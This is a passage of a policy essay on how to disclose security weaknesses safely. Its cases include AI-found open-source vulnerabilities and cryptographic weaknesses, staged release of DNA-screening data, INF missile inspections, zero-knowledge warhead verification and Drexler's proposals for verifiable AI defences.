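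The gap is also growing. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) notes that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September but recorded only 15 more fixes. If maintainers produced all 629 patches since April and kept up that average pace, they would need about four more years to clear the reports they already have.

Too few people have the skills to check the reports. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes the company's human reviewers as the bottleneck. The service scans a project's code for free if its maintainers sign up, but VulnCheck objects that it leaves them to check the reports. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of the 34 reports published from the service did not describe vulnerabilities.

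AI can also write patches, but has not done so reliably. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) tested how well two models from mid-2026 repaired six serious flaws under varying instructions. Their patches often blocked only some of the ways to exploit a flaw, and sometimes changed how the program behaved. Stronger models have appeared since, so the results may already be too pessimistic.

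Anthropic also holds about 28,000 possible flaws that it has not reported, after subtracting the findings that outside firms have checked and those that went straight to maintainers. If only half of them are real, the company knows of 14,000 flaws that the maintainers may not know about. The hashes keep that information out of the public ledger, but they don't protect the company's own files. A thief who copied those files, as hackers did with Microsoft's list of unfixed flaws in 2013, could attack hundreds of programs.

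### Does a count of unfixed flaws invite attack?

Anthropic's figures imply that 4,458 reported flaws are still unpatched, in up to 680 projects. This is aggregate transparency and, as in the example of the two sites, it does little to help an attacker choose a target. The total could encourage attackers who had assumed that searching wasn't worth the effort. But attackers can read open-source code and run their own AI models on it, so most of them presumably already know that searching is worthwhile.

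The entries that name a project are more informative. At least 13 of the listed records from CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws, are for wolfSSL, which programs use to encrypt their connections. An attacker might conclude that wolfSSL has other flaws still to be found, or that Anthropic has searched it so thoroughly that other programs would be easier targets.

So far there is little sign that attackers have benefited. VulnCheck traced 442 CVE records to Anthropic, about 0.5 percent of the year's total, and knew of only two that attackers had exploited. These figures leave out attacks that nobody has noticed and flaws that have no public record yet.

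The count does little to reassure users either. Users learn from it that thousands of flaws remain, but not which programs to avoid. It is more useful to companies that depend on free software and could pay for repairs. It also exposes Anthropic to criticism, since VulnCheck based its unfavourable review on the company's own numbers. When the American intelligence agencies reported on their disclosures for 2023, they left out the equivalent figure, the number of flaws they had kept secret.

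A rival government would learn more from how quickly weaknesses are repaired than from their total number. If the backlog of unrepaired weaknesses shrank every month, the search would seem more likely to be defensive. A growing backlog may only mean that maintainers are overworked, but a suspicious reader could see it as a growing stock of weapons.

### A candidate standard and some old numbers

Someone who finds a weakness in a defence can publish it without putting anyone at risk if nobody depends on that defence yet. HAWK was a candidate for an American standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. Its designers meant it to withstand quantum computers, which could break most of today's signatures if anyone builds a large enough one. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding a serious problem.

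In July 2026, Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. For example, a key meant to withstand 2^128 guesses would withstand only about 2^64, which is within reach of very large computers. The search took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. PostQuantum.com reported that HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. An AI model had found what the human reviewers missed, but the public review still served its purpose, and no one had to replace any equipment.

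Three months later, Anthropic's researchers used Claude to answer an older question about elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects much of the world's internet traffic. Everyone using a given standard shares the same curves. For a standard adopted in 2000, the NSA supplied the "seed" numbers that determine some of these curves and did not explain where they came from. An agency that secretly knew how to break a small fraction of curves could have tried seeds until one produced a weak curve. Some cryptographers therefore suspected a backdoor, a hidden weakness that only the NSA could use.

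People searching for the origin of the seeds had followed an NSA employee's recollection that they came from a joke phrase. In *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that an internal model had found the real source in under half an hour. It was an ordinary random number generator started from a computer's clock. This makes a backdoor much less plausible, because it leaves little room for choosing the seeds to suit a secret attack. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer who had offered a bounty for the answer, reproduced the result.

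Explaining the seeds in 2000 would have given an attacker nothing useful and would have spared the NSA two decades of suspicion. The agency may have lost the record rather than hidden it, since its own employee misremembered the source, but outsiders had no way to tell which.

### Warning the public without naming the weakness

The United States faced a much harder decision over encryption already in use. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, traces the decision to private talks that began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and a federal centre for AI standards that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

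The first official public warning came on 2 December, when the NSA advised operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. The NSA disclosed that AI companies had made discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but did not name the systems (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Eight American technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the advice the same day.

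On 3 December Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said the agency had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He would not name the algorithms either, and referred questions about who had found the weakness to the NSA.

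Two days later, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses had always existed, posed no immediate threat and did not affect the American post-quantum standards. They had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

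Releasing the information in stages made sense because users had to start migrating before anyone could safely publish the attack. Even OpenAI and Anthropic, which knew the details, expected to need until the first half of 2027 to migrate their own systems. Publishing everything in December 2026 would have exposed anyone still migrating, but users would have kept to slower schedules if they had been told nothing.

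Encryption also differs from ordinary software because moving to a new system doesn't protect old messages. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. If a hospital changes its encryption in 2027, someone who copied its traffic in 2026 could still read that traffic once a practical attack exists. The details of the attack will remain sensitive for as long as the old messages do.

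Specialists could still infer a lot from the vague warning. Valsorda concluded that the weakness probably lay in 256-bit elliptic curves, that RSA might do as a stopgap, and that the attack ran on ordinary computers. He reasoned that a quantum attack would not be a serious threat without great progress in building quantum computers, and the NSA hadn't mentioned any such progress. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing and told people to assume that the warning covered anything using RSA or elliptic curves.

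Such clues could save a foreign laboratory a lot of work. Suppose it could search ten kinds of encryption, only one of which has a weakness that its model could find. Searching them in random order would take 5.5 attempts on average, or 1.5 if official statements and public guesses had narrowed the choice to two. Merely knowing that a weakness exists also makes the search more worthwhile. The NSA presumably accepted this risk because it could hardly tell people which systems to replace without indicating where the problem was.

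The curves that Valsorda guesses are weak include P-256, which uses a seed from the NSA, and Curve25519, which does not. If he is right about both, the weakness comes from mathematics that the curves share rather than from anything the NSA planted. The agency might still have known about it before the AI companies did.

The secrecy also confused the public. On 30 November, two days before the NSA's advisory, Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the new post-quantum standards. Independent cryptographers judged it impractical, but many readers could not tell whether the NSA was warning about the same discovery. Rumours also circulated that AI was about to solve a famous mathematical problem with consequences for encryption. Bitcoin, which relies on cryptography, fell sharply. In *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay,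 2026), an American official gives the reassurance in the title and adds that nobody needs to hoard food.

In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, Knodel (2026) uses the episode to argue for sometimes waiting to communicate. Anthropic had shared its lattice results privately in November before it published them. But waiting works best while a finding is still secret. Once rumours are circulating, a short official explanation can do more good than silence. The companies' assurance that their two sets of findings were unrelated gave attackers almost no useful information, and would have prevented some of the confusion if it had accompanied the first warning.

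### Should the research stop?

The NSA also tried to control what the companies would discover next. According to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), two unnamed sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the agency's request. Anthropic reportedly paused in October and Google in November. The companies' joint statement did not mention a pause, and VandeHei found it unclear whether all of them had agreed to one.

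According to the same two sources, the NSA was considering stricter rules. These would require people in the AI industry to hold American security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work, limit commercial users' use of AI to find weaknesses, and let the agency see any significant code-breaking result first. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be compulsory. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide who sees such work and when.

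The best-known objection came from Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), she argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories. Cryptographers trust a system after it survives repeated attempts to break it. If they stop trying, they will know less about whether the replacements are safe.

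HAWK supports this argument, since an AI model found a weakness in HAWK before anyone had deployed it. So do the two companies' separate discoveries. If both found the same weakness within months of each other, the chance of rediscovery is far higher than researchers have estimated for ordinary software flaws. One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models were only 90 days behind. On those numbers, the United States would lose most of its lead in a long pause.

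The NSA's case depends more on the risk of theft than on the risk of rediscovery. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal the companies' work. Research that turns a theoretical weakness into a practical attack produces something worth stealing, and the companies are largely responsible for their own security. A pause is therefore easier to justify for building working attacks on systems already in use than for testing their replacements, because stopping those tests would deprive defenders of information they need. Goldwasser's argument against slowing research, which the joint statement cited, is strongest for testing replacements. The companies kept their own methods secret, which is consistent with her call for careful disclosure.

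### Screening orders for DNA

Scientists had already tried a more formal way of releasing a weakness in stages. Companies that make DNA to order use software to compare each order with known dangerous sequences, such as the genetic instructions for a toxin or part of a dangerous virus. In 2023 researchers at Microsoft began to examine whether AI tools for designing proteins could produce versions of dangerous proteins that the software would not recognise.

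Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues used AI to generate more than 70,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins and ran the corresponding DNA sequences through four screening tools. They worked entirely on computers and made none of the proteins. Their results appeared in *Science* in October 2025 as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. The screening tools recognised the natural proteins well, but their results on the variants differed widely, and one missed more than three quarters of them.

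The researchers told the US government and the makers of the tools about the weakness before they published. Several makers were partners in the study and helped develop and test a fix. After the updates, the tools caught on average about 97 percent of the variants that computer models rated most likely to work like the original protein. This figure can't be compared directly with the earlier failure rate, which covered one tool and all the variants. It also depends on the models' predictions, since the researchers did not test whether any of the variants would have been harmful.

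The team gave the sensitive data and methods to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), an independent organisation in Geneva that controls access to them. Publishing everything would have let other scientists check the work and improve the tools, but it would also have given attackers a list of sequences that had escaped detection. Withholding all the data would have left readers to take the results on trust. IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by how dangerous it is. Researchers who want access must explain who they are and what they intend to do with it, and experts review their requests. Those who are approved sign an agreement that limits how they may use and share the material.

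Microsoft gave IBBIS money to maintain the arrangement, whose rules allow the release of material that has become harmless. *Science* accepted the arrangement in place of full publication. The published paper disclosed that the weakness existed and how much the fix had helped, while the details went only to people with a reason to need them. A vetted researcher could still leak the details, or an attacker could steal them from a laboratory that had signed the agreement. But the software makers had already improved their tools, so the data were less useful to an attacker than they would have been before the fix.

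### How the arrangements look from abroad

The three arrangements gave the first warning, and the power to decide what followed, to different people.

| Weakness | Who heard first | Who heard next | What the public received | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws in open-source software | Security firms working for Anthropic, or the maintainers | The maintainers, if a firm checked the flaw first | Hashes and totals, then details when the disclosure window closes | Anthropic, under its own policy |
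| Encryption in current use | The US government | The British agency and some American companies | A warning and advice on what to use instead | The AI companies and the US government together |
| DNA screening | The makers of screening tools and the US government | Readers whom IBBIS has vetted | The results and how well the fix worked | The authors and *Science*, and then IBBIS for each request |

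Other governments have most to gain from the first arrangement, because they use the same free programs. But Microsoft and Cisco could search their own private code with an unreleased model, while a foreign competitor outside the programme had to use weaker ones. Bier's work on visible defences suggests that attackers might then switch from the American products to the foreign ones. The tiers introduced in October may reduce this disadvantage, depending on which foreign companies qualify.

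The encryption case looks worse to other governments. The NSA both protects American communications and breaks foreign ones, and the same mathematical result could help with both. Even Britain, one of the closest US allies, learned of the result through classified channels and would not discuss who had found it. A Chinese or Indian official had only the public advice to replace current encryption. That advice was useful, since anyone can adopt the post-quantum standards. But the official would also have to consider that the NSA might be using the weakness to read foreign messages while everyone else was still switching.

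Requiring that the NSA see results first would strengthen that suspicion, just as China's 48-hour reporting rule raises it about Chinese spies. Washington could answer that it warned the public and that its rule would cover only code-breaking. But foreign governments would have to trust the United States not to exploit a result before issuing the next warning. One of Reuters' sources said some non-American cryptographers already face the prospect that the United States will classify their work and bar them from reading it. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, expects foreign companies to continue the research anyway.

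The DNA arrangement avoids part of this problem because an organisation outside the US government decides who may see the data. A researcher from a country on bad terms with the US can apply, though the experts might still refuse. Encryption research would be harder to run this way, because an attack on a system that billions of people use is far more valuable to a spy than a list of sequences that updated tools can mostly detect.

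Washington could still borrow one feature of Anthropic's ledger by publishing a hash of the full description of the encryption weakness now and releasing the description once most users have moved. The hash would reveal nothing in the meantime. After the release, other governments could confirm that the warning was about a real weakness and that the United States had described it accurately from the day the hash appeared. They still could not find out how long the NSA had already known about the weakness or whose messages the agency had read.

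## Nuclear inspections that show a result and hide the details

Publishing a hash only postpones disclosure, because the full description has to be released later. Nuclear negotiators have tried to let a rival confirm one fact about a weapon without ever learning the rest. They succeeded at a Soviet missile factory in the late 1980s, and scientists have been trying to do the same for warheads ever since.

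### Washington drops its own proposal

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. Under the treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States destroyed 846, according to the National Security Archive (2019). Satellites could count missile silos, but many of these missiles travelled on trucks that could move at night, so the two sides needed inspectors. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2007), it was the first American treaty to allow US inspectors into the Soviet Union and Soviet inspectors into the United States.

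The United States at first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", with almost unlimited access to any site connected with missiles. Coe and Vaynman date this proposal to the first round of talks, in 1980–83, but the National Security Archive dates it to March 1987. Moscow had refused intrusive inspections for decades, and Washington had sometimes proposed inspections it would not have considered safe for itself, confident that the Soviets would refuse and look bad.

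This time the Soviets accepted, which surprised the Americans. The chief Soviet negotiator, Yuli Vorontsov, even pointed out that the American plan kept inspectors at the gates of missile factories, and offered to let them inside.

US officials now had to consider that Soviet inspectors in American factories might learn about stealth technology, advanced radar and manufacturing methods. They nicknamed the idea the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let the Soviets inspect even a breakfast-cereal plant. The CIA recommended against any on-site inspections. In 1988 William Burns, the head of the US arms control agency, told Congress that such inspections would put American security at risk unnecessarily. The final treaty confined inspectors to listed sites and let each side permanently monitor the gates of one factory.

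At a Politburo meeting about conventional forces in August 1986, Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the Soviet chief of the general staff, warned that inspectors would find weak and disorganised divisions in Europe and "see all that shame". British ministers had feared much the same in 1933, but in the Soviet case the politicians outvoted the marshal. The foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, later wrote that the opposition to inspections had basically been an effort to hide weaknesses and inadequacies. Coe and Vaynman take him to mean weaknesses that threatened the generals' careers more than the country. Exposure was also less dangerous for the Soviet Union than for Britain, because a rival who learned that Soviet infantry was in poor order would still face thousands of nuclear warheads.

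### The sensor at the factory gate

The hardest case was a factory at Votkinsk, west of the Urals. It had made the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and still made the SS-25, a permitted intercontinental missile. The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* explains that American inspectors had to be sure no SS-20 was leaving inside a slightly larger SS-25. Opening every canister would have settled the question but also shown the Americans one of the most advanced Soviet missiles.

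The two missiles had identical first stages, but their second stages differed in size. American engineers therefore designed an X-ray scanner, called CargoScan, that measured the second stage through the closed canister. Inspectors could tell which missile was inside but learned little else about it. The Soviets later complained that the scanner's images were several centimetres larger than the two sides had agreed, so they were evidently keeping a close check on how much it revealed.

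Engineers began this work well before diplomats needed it. The Pentagon asked Sandia National Laboratories for ideas in late 1983, after the first talks broke down, and Sandia later built a full-scale demonstration site. *The Significance of Strategic Foresight in Verification Technologies*, a Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory study, concludes that the methods mattered because they were ready when the politics changed.

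Jack Matlock, then the American ambassador in Moscow, thought the new Soviet position on verification became a symbol of growing trust. His view is some evidence that partial transparency reassured a rival. But Gorbachev was also making large concessions on the missiles themselves at the time, so inspections can't fully explain the trust.

The scanner also had limits. It did not stop inspectors at the gate from counting the permitted missiles that left, and it covered only one factory. Negotiators knew that the Soviet Union could hide some violations, but accepted this because they thought they would detect enough. Inspections under the treaty ended in 2001. The United States withdrew in August 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. The scanner could not have settled that dispute because it was built to recognise SS-20s at Votkinsk.

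### Turning a measurement into a yes or no

The INF Treaty eliminated missiles but did not require checks on the warheads they carried. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) points out that it left out warheads in storage and short-range weapons. A treaty on scrapping warheads would need a way to check that each one is real, since a state could otherwise dismantle a dummy and hide the weapon. But measurements that can identify a warhead also reveal what it is made of and how it is built, which could help another country build one or a rival judge how well the weapon works.

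Since the 1990s, laboratories have tried to solve this with information barriers. An instrument takes the sensitive measurement, a computer analyses it inside a sealed system, and the inspector sees only a green or a red light.

Both sides have to trust the box. The host, the state that owns the warhead, worries that the box secretly stores or transmits the data. The inspector worries that the host has rigged it to show green. In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston call the host's check certification and the inspector's check authentication. Both checks are very hard with modern electronics, because a chip may contain millions of parts too small for X-ray imaging to resolve. Some researchers have suggested using computers from the 1980s, whose parts are larger and simpler.

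The two sides must also agree on what produces a green light. One method tests for agreed attributes, such as a minimum amount of plutonium. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on such a system from 1996 to 2002. The host does not have to present a secret reference object, but it knows the minimum that will pass. If that minimum is half of what the warhead contains, the host can submit an object with half the plutonium and keep the rest.

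The alternative is to compare each item with a template, a warhead that the inspector already accepts as genuine. This makes it much harder to hold back material, but the comparison needs a far more detailed measurement, so the box contains more secret information that must be protected.

### Two cups of marbles

In *Nature* in June 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston described a way to compare two warheads without recording secret information about them. They adapted the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic procedure that convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Physics World's *Nuclear-inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* explains the idea with two cups of marbles.

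Alice wants to prove to Bob that both cups hold the same number of marbles, X, without telling him what X is. Out of his sight, she puts 100 − X marbles into each of two buckets. Bob chooses which cup she empties into which bucket, and then counts the marbles. Each bucket should contain

(100 − X) + X = 100

If X is 37, the buckets start with 63 each, and if X is 12, they start with 88 each. Either way, Bob sees 100 in each bucket at the end, so he learns that the cups match but nothing about X.

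Suppose Alice is cheating, and the cups hold 37 and 30 marbles. She can prepare one bucket with 63 marbles and the other with 70. If Bob pairs the cups and buckets as she hopes, both totals are 100. If he pairs them the other way, he counts 107 in one bucket and 93 in the other. Alice gets away with it half the time in one round, but only one time in 32 over five rounds if she has to prepare new buckets each time.

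A failed test also reveals part of the secret, since Bob can guess from 107 and 93 that the cups differ by seven. John Finney of University College London told Physics World that he liked this feature because it discourages the host from cheating. But an honest host who makes a mistake with the buckets also reveals part of the secret.

The inspection sends a beam of neutrons through the object, which blocks some of them, and detectors on the far side count the rest. Beforehand, the host loads each detector with a count equal to the number of neutrons a genuine warhead would block there. The inspector chooses at the last minute which set of detectors goes with which object. If the object is genuine, every detector ends up with the total it would have recorded with nothing in the way, so the inspector sees a blank picture.

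### Aluminium and steel cubes

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tested the method at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. Their stand-in for a warhead was a pattern of two-inch aluminium and steel cubes under an aluminium hood. Seven glass tubes stood behind it, filled with gel containing tiny droplets, some of which turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. The tubes have no electronics to tamper with, and they keep their existing bubbles as new ones form.

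The team set the expected total at about 1,200 bubbles per detector, summed over ten exposures. It then tested four fakes and one object identical to the reference. The table shows how often a genuine object would produce a result at least as uneven as the one observed.

| Object under the hood | Chance of such a result from a genuine object |
|---|---|
| Identical to the reference | 47 percent |
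| Cubes swapped from left to right | Less than one in a trillion |
| One steel cube added | Less than one in a trillion |
| One steel cube removed | Less than one in a trillion |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 1.3 percent |

The method easily caught the first three fakes. The last was harder to detect, and an inspector who rejected only results that a genuine item would produce less than 1 percent of the time would have accepted it. Longer exposures would help, because random variation grows only with the square root of the bubble count. The variation is about 35 bubbles, or 3 percent, at a count of 1,200, and would be about 110, or less than 1 percent, at 12,000.

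The random variation in the bubble count must not reveal anything either. In an ideal version it doesn't, because it depends only on the total. A detector that starts with 700 bubbles and gains 500 varies as much as one that starts with 900 and gains 300, so an inspector can't tell the two apart by measuring many identical warheads.

Philippe and colleagues also calculated a cheating host's best chance of escaping detection. Suppose the host presents ten objects, one the genuine reference and nine identical fakes, and prepares matching detectors for each. The host escapes if the inspector happens to pair the genuine object with the genuine set of detectors, which has a 10 percent chance. If the test also misses a mismatch a tenth of the time, the chance of escape rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19 percent. A second independent round would reduce it to about 4 percent.

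These results show that the principle works with real neutrons and detectors. They are much weaker evidence that it would work on warheads, since the team used one beam energy, measured from one angle, and tested no plutonium or uranium.

### Progress since 2016

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have worked on a different way to hide the measurement. They place a foil in the beam with the warhead, and only the host knows what the foil contains. Suppose the detector records 12 percent of the beam. The warhead may have let through 30 percent and the foil 40 percent of that, or the warhead 20 percent and the foil 60 percent of that. The inspector can't tell which, but two identical warheads measured with the same foil will give the same number.

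Vavrek (2017) reported in *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* that an X-ray version of this kind of inspection could distinguish stand-ins for real warheads from fakes. The X-ray version responds to individual isotopes, the variants of an element that matter in a bomb. Engel and Danagoulian (2019) demonstrated a neutron version in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*.

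These systems still relied on digital electronics. In 2026 Kowitt and colleagues replaced the electronics with a circuit of about 500 ordinary parts, each large enough to X-ray or take apart. Different isotopes absorb neutrons of different energies, and slower neutrons arrive later, so the circuit counts only neutrons that arrive in two agreed time windows. Only 15 of its parts carry the raw signal. In tests it distinguished highly enriched uranium, which can fuel a bomb, from depleted uranium, which stood in for a fake.

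This makes the equipment much easier to trust, but Kowitt and colleagues acknowledge that someone could still substitute a part during manufacture or shipping, and that they have no procedure yet for checking the detector, the power supply and the cables.

Measurements that each produce a single number can still give away too much if inspectors collect enough of them. *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (Fichtlscherer, Kemp and Brandt, 2026) shows how to reconstruct an object from several measurements, each of which gives only the fraction of X-rays that got through. The calculation assumes a symmetrical object and leaves out the secret foil, so a real inspection should reveal less. But inspectors want to measure from many angles, because a fake that passes from one side may fail from another. Each extra angle also gives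 them more data for reconstructing the object, so negotiators would have to agree on how many angles to allow.

The Chinese scientists Lyu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) have a different objection to existing methods. In *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm Based on Interactive Zero Knowledge*, they argue that templates can leak secrets and work only for warheads of the same design. They trained a neural network on simulated measurements to recognise a real warhead without a template. According to The Star's *China unveils world's first AI nuke inspector* (2025), the project had overcome only its first obstacle, and the team could not publish specific data because warhead designs are classified. The approach may bring back the problem of the sealed box, because a neural network is much harder to examine than a circuit of 500 parts. An inspector would have to trust whoever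 trained it.

### What a match doesn't prove

A test can show that two objects match without showing that either is a warhead. In *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a review from Sandia National Laboratories, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues observe that every item a state declares could be an identical empty container. The inspector therefore needs at least one warhead that is certainly real. The usual suggestion is to take one from a deployed missile the inspector chooses, since a state is unlikely to put dummies on the missiles it relies on. Someone then has to guard that warhead continuously, because it must be present at every later test.

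Small errors can also reveal an honest host's secrets. If a warhead sits slightly out of line with the detectors, its edges show up in a picture that should be blank. If the beam fails to switch on, the inspector sees only what the host loaded beforehand and can work out the whole secret from that, as Bob could if he saw a bucket with 63 marbles in it.

Even a perfect test covers only the objects that the host presents. If inspectors confirm 1,000 warheads, the host may still have another 50 in a tunnel. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes a prototype that would let states track declared warheads without revealing operational details, but it would not track undeclared ones. Finding those would still take spies, satellites or inspectors with the right to search elsewhere, which brings back the trade-off between transparency and security.

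Matching could still help with some disputes about defences. Russia worried that the United States would put faster interceptors in Poland. In principle, a matching test could show that a launch tube held an interceptor of the same model whose speed Russian radars had measured, without revealing how it found its target. The test would not show how many interceptors the United States had elsewhere, or what it would install the following year.

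It also would not show that the interceptor works, because two identical interceptors may both miss. Whether a defence is adequate depends on how many missiles the attacker fires, what decoys they carry and how well the crews perform, so measuring the hardware cannot settle the question. A host loses nothing when its rival learns that a warhead is genuine, but whether a defence is adequate may be the most sensitive fact of all, because a failing result for a named base would show an attacker where to strike.

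### Reviewing nuclear security in private

Countries want to know that their neighbours' plutonium is protected from theft, but no country can safely publish the weak points in its guards and fences. Since the mid-1990s, the IAEA has offered a partial solution, the International Physical Protection Advisory Service. At a government's invitation, experts from several countries compare its laws and security arrangements with international guidance, and usually visit one or more sites. They give the government a confidential report with recommendations, and may return some years later to see how it has responded.

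An outside reviewer may notice weaknesses that local officials have stopped seeing, and the report goes to the people who can fix them. Other governments usually learn little except that the review took place, although some hosts have published edited versions of their reports. The reviews therefore probably do more to improve security than to demonstrate it to others.

Governments also decide how much the reviewers see. When the United States hosted a mission in 2013, the team visited a civilian research reactor in Maryland. Britain, France and China have also hosted missions, but Russia and India had not by 2019. Most of the world's weapons-usable material is in military programmes, which these reviews don't normally cover.

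States have understandable reasons to limit or refuse a review. They regard nuclear security as a national responsibility. The visiting experts take what they remember home to other governments, and the report gathers a site's weaknesses into one document, which a spy could steal. Like the Soviet generals who did not want inspectors to see their divisions, officials may also fear that a bad report would embarrass them. The countries with the weakest security may therefore be the least willing to ask for help.

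Publishing a simple pass or fail would put more pressure on them, but it would also guide attackers, as in the example of the two sites. Even if only the passes were public, a thief would look first at the sites without one. It is safer for a government to repair the faults, invite the team back, and then publish the team's finding that it has carried out the recommendations. Foreign governments would learn that outsiders had found problems and later confirmed the repairs. They would still have to trust, in part, that the guards could stop a well-armed gang, because the reviewers assess a site's security without trying to break in.

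## Proposals for showing that AI defences are defensive

Arms control has relied on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, such as detector readings from a nuclear warhead. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that AI has no equivalent. A program that searches its owner's networks for flaws to patch could also search a rival's for flaws to exploit, and an inspector might see no difference. Several researchers nevertheless expect AI to make it easier for states to prove that their defences are only defensive.

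### Drexler's proposal

The most ambitious proposal comes from Eric Drexler, a former senior research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* (2024), he argues that AI will greatly expand what he calls implementation capacity, the ability to design, build and adapt complex systems quickly and at scale. States could then build defences in enormous numbers. Drexler thinks it is misleading to ask whether a technology favours attack or defence, because anyone who asks this is assuming that both sides deploy on roughly the same scale.

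Suppose an interceptor stops an incoming missile one time in four. One interceptor per missile would be a poor defence, but 20 per missile would let only about 0.3 percent of missiles through, if the interceptors failed independently.

Drexler wants rivals to deploy such defences together and verify each other's as they do. *Coercive Cooperation* describes "precisely constrained weapon systems" that a rival could recognise as defensive. In Jervis's terms, verification would let states tell defence from offence, and sheer numbers would give defence the advantage.

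The verification would depend on structured transparency, the use of technical and institutional arrangements that let a chosen party learn a chosen fact and nothing else. Drexler helped develop the idea with Trask, Bluemke and colleagues in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020). They trace many disputes over sharing information to "the copy problem", in which a sender loses control of information once someone else has a copy. A state avoids much of this problem by sharing only the answer to an agreed question.

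In *Security without Dystopia* (2024), Drexler lists ways for a state to show a rival that its AI defences are defensive while limiting what it reveals. The state could limit how many questions the rival may ask, block some kinds of question, delay the answers, or require several parties to approve a sensitive request. AI could also search secret records inside a secure facility and report only what the two sides had agreed to look for. Drexler points to Cold War precedents, such as limits on how many times inspectors could visit missile sites.

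*Coercive Cooperation* illustrates the choice between defence and dominance with invented payoffs. If two states both settle for defence, each gains 95. If only one seeks dominance, it gains 100 and the other loses 100. If both seek it, each may win or lose 100, and neither can predict which. At even odds, each would average 0.

These payoffs have the same structure as the game in which two states hoard software flaws. Without verification, each state does better by seeking dominance, whether the other cooperates (100 rather than 95) or also seeks dominance (0 rather than −100). If monitoring catches an attempt at dominance with probability p, early enough for the other state to join the race, the attempt is worth 100 × (1 − p), which is less than 95 once p exceeds 5 percent. If cooperation were worth only 60, p would have to exceed 40 percent.

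The proposal needs much less monitoring if cooperation is nearly as good as victory, and Drexler expects it to be. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* imagines an economy a thousand times larger, in which winning a bigger share would hardly justify risking a war. He concedes that his payoffs may leave out the joy of crushing an adversary or recovering sacred territory, and governments have fought many wars for such things. Few governments would accept a 95 percent chance of missing a rival's attempt at dominance, even if the rival had little reason to make one.

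Drexler wants analysts to prepare plans that leaders could adopt later, when the dangers of an AI arms race have become harder to ignore. He doesn't ask governments to change policy yet. The scanner at Votkinsk supports this part of his argument, because it was ready when diplomats needed it.

### What the proposal leaves open

Drexler acknowledges that large systems for sharing information would be complex, might fail, and would have to earn both sides' trust. But he doesn't specify what a rival should learn about the gaps in a defence. He writes that advanced AI resources, "properly positioned, can thwart anything". An attacker would therefore most like to know where they are badly positioned. In a footnote, he adds that uncertainty sometimes stabilises relations between states, and that structured transparency has a counterpart in "tailored opacity". This suggests he would let states hide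 their gaps, but he doesn't explain how a rival could tell a hidden gap from a hidden weapon.

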